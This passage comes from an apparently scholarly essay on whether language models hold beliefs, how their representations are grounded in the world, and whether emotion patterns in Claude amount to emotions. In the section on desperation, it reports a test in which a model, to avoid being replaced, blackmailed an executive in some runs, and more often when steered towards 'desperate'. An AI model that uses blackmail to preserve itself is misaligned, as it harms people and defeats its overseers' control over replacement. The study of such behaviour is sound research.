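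Collin Burns and colleagues trained a probe on coherence instead, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a probe that gives "even" a probability of 0.8 should give "odd" 0.2. This probe also proved fragile when Herrmann and Levinstein tested it on negations. They point out that many things besides belief are coherent. For example, a probe that reported what is true in an imaginary world where Lyon is the capital of France could be consistent and still wrong about France.

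There is weak evidence against uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern separating true statements from false ones can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities, so the model may track truth in several separate ways. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they require uniformity partly because it is useful to researchers, who want to read a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't know the answers. That makes it the least convincing of the four as a condition on belief itself. We would still say that Ann had beliefs about both cities and numbers if her brain stored the two differently.

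Marks and Tegmark also tested whether a model uses the hidden states that seemed to mark truth, by changing them while it judged whether a statement was true or false. But a belief should also affect what a model does when the task doesn't mention truth. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If pushing its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood made it recommend the newspaper, that would be better evidence of belief than its answer changing from "true" to "false".

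A later experiment shows that a probe can mislead even when it does well on material like its training data. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions a speaker in a dialogue was feeling. On dialogues held out from training, it identified hidden emotions correctly 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But the ordinary documents that activated it most strongly contained little recognisable emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. The same could happen to a truth probe that passed every test on statements like those it was trained on.

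### Beliefs about Poland or about "Poland"

A state could do well on all four standards and still not be about the world. When a model outputs "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", its hidden states may represent a fact about the two places, or only a fact about which words people write together.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how a model's vectors, the lists of numbers that make up its hidden states, could refer to anything in the world without people interpreting them. They illustrate the difficulty with a story by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two English speakers on separate islands talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and replies to the islanders itself. Its messages about coconuts may make sense to them, but the octopus has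 never connected the signal for "coconut" with a coconut.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five meanings of "grounding", such as linking a word to other words or to sensory images. They argue that only referential grounding, the link between a representation and the thing it stands for, solves the vector grounding problem. The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), takes two conditions for this link from teleosemantics. An internal state must carry information about the thing, and selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

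Text can supply the information, because people write about the world. Most of us know about quarks only through books and diagrams. For selection, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to fine-tuning, the further training that makes chatbots helpful and accurate. If a state survives this training because it helps the model give true answers about Warsaw, it has the function of carrying information about Warsaw. They suggest more tentatively that predicting text can be enough in narrow domains such as board games. Adding a camera or a robot body isn't necessary, and it isn't sufficient either, since a model could learn only patterns of pixels from the camera.

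Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, reaches a similar conclusion from structural theories, which compare inner representations to maps. In several language models, the hidden states for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves, with similar colours close together. But people also use "red" and "orange" in similar sentences. The model may be exploiting the pattern of word use, in which case the match with the colours is only a by-product.

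Williams therefore asks whether the model's processing responds to the arrangement, and whether its success depends on how well the arrangement matches the world. Jack Merullo and colleagues found evidence on the first point by extracting the vector that a model added when it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added it to the hidden state for "China", the answer became "Beijing", and with "Somalia" it became "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, but the successes suggest that the model uses a general relation between countries and capitals.

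To explain why success matters, Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still says "Warsaw" has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write, but failed if its task is to name the capital. Like Shea, Williams determines a model's task by its history. Training on text rewards predicting the likely next word, whether or not the resulting sentence is true. Fine-tuning on human ratings can reward answers because they are true, so a fine-tuned model can have the task of getting the facts right.

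The argument is weaker where raters are likely to be wrong. If most raters thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, fine-tuning would reward "Sydney", and the resulting state would seem to have the function of tracking what raters accept. The problem is smaller for facts that raters routinely look up. So a model's states may be about the world on some subjects and about human opinion on others.

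Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model's hidden states represent the world or only word use. For example, people probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. Researchers could adjust the hidden states to match either the real capitals or the common word pairs more closely, and see which adjustment helps more. They would judge a model trained only on text by how well it predicts words, and a fine-tuned model by whether its answers are true. In 2023, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test. They pushed a model's hidden states for cities away from the correct coordinates, and the model became worse at saying which country a city was in. But they didn't make the matching change for word use, and they judged models trained only to predict text by whether their answers were true.

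Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters but holds that the problem is unsolved. A commenter on a post by Coelho Mollo and Millière objected that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour. If those states have content too, then content is very common. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, because they don't claim that a system with grounded states has a mind or understands anything.

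*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Among other things, it provides a standard for when a representation is in error. A belief needs such a standard, but so does a fuel gauge, which has no beliefs, so meeting this requirement isn't enough to make a model's inner representation a belief.

### Representing desperation and being desperate

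Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for representations of emotions in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. For each word, they averaged the hidden states across its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral text.

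The resulting patterns respond to more than emotional words. In one prompt, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" pattern was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, though the rest of the prompt was the same.

Changing the patterns also changed what the model did. In one test, an earlier version of the model played an assistant that could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive about an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that steering the model towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate to 72%, and steering it the other way reduced the rate to zero.

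These results are good evidence that the model represents the concept of desperation. The claim that the pattern does for the model what desperation does for a person is stronger, and the claim that the model is desperate is stronger still. Sofroniew and colleagues say that the model has "functional emotions", meaning that representations of emotion concepts lead it to behave like a person influenced by an emotion. They don't claim that it feels anything.

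Goldenberg and Gross accept that the patterns represent emotion concepts but deny that they function as emotions. One of their reasons is that the same emotion produces varied activity in human brains, whereas Claude has one consistent pattern for fear. This is not a strong objection, because Sofroniew and colleagues averaged over 1,200 stories. Averaging would produce a single pattern for fear even if the individual cases varied widely.

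Goldenberg and Gross's other reason is better. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. They argue that Claude's patterns only alter what it writes, as any other part of the context does, because the model performs the same fixed series of calculations whatever it represents. However, some of those calculations use the hidden states to determine how much each word draws on earlier words. Researchers could test whether strengthening the "afraid" pattern makes the model draw more heavily on threatening parts of a text, and for how long. Goldenberg and Gross say that lasting changes of this kind across several parts of a model's processing would persuade them that it had emotions, even without a body.

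It is also unclear whose emotion the patterns represent. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same patterns represent emotions in Claude, the user and characters in stories, and they found no lasting record of how Claude itself was supposed to feel. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that an emotion of the model's own would have to track its history and circumstances in a way that the emotion concepts in its training text couldn't fully explain. In one of Anthropic's examples, the "desperate" pattern became active during a coding session when Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens, the pieces of text that count towards its limit. A pattern learned from stories about people running out of time might respond in the same way, so the example may not meet this test even though it involves Claude's own circumstances.

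Researchers could mistake a language model's representation of a character's belief for one of the model's own beliefs. If Juana thinks her keys are in the drawer but Kristi has moved them, a model that follows the story has to represent Juana's belief without sharing it. Researchers have decoded what characters in a story believe from a model's hidden states, and changing those states affected the model's answers about the characters.

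### Whose belief would it be?

The best case for ascribing beliefs to a model is that they would explain both its successes and its mistakes. If one state led a model to name Warsaw as Poland's capital, send a traveller there to find an embassy and correct a friend who said Kraków, the belief that Warsaw is the capital would explain all three. It would also predict the model's mistakes if the capital moved. People who follow Davidson might not require a single state, as long as the model's behaviour made sense as a whole. Herrmann and Levinstein add the practical reason that a reliable way to read a model's beliefs could help people detect deception.

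People who don't ascribe beliefs to language models can accept much of this. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, separates competence at a task from agency. On this view, language models simulate discourse, and their fluent writing isn't evidence of beliefs or desires, though dismissing their abilities would also be a mistake. A model can write as an astronomer in one conversation and as someone who thinks the Earth is flat in the next. Information about the Earth's shape might help it play both parts, but the model could contain that information without believing it, as an encyclopaedia does.

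An obvious reply is that novelists have beliefs of their own, whatever their characters think. Researchers could test whether a model does too by asking it to write as a person who knows little geography. Williams describes a possible model that starts from the real capitals and then changes its answer to suit the speaker. If the same state for "Canberra" were active when the model gave an expert's correct answer and an ignorant speaker's wrong one, and if altering that state changed both answers as expected, the model would have a view that didn't depend on the part it was playing. If the state changed with the speaker, that would support Lin.

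No experiment would persuade someone who holds, as another reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's post did, that causal relations can never amount to meaning, however complicated. But for those who think belief depends on what a state does, a further test could separate believing from supposing. Researchers could give a model convincing evidence that Poland had moved its capital to Kraków, and in a separate conversation ask it to imagine this for a story. In each conversation, they would then ask it to plan a real visit to an embassy. A model with beliefs should look for the embassy in Kraków after seeing the evidence, but not after writing the story. If it treated the two cases alike, its state for the capital would carry information and guide what it wrote, but that state wouldn't be aiming at the truth.
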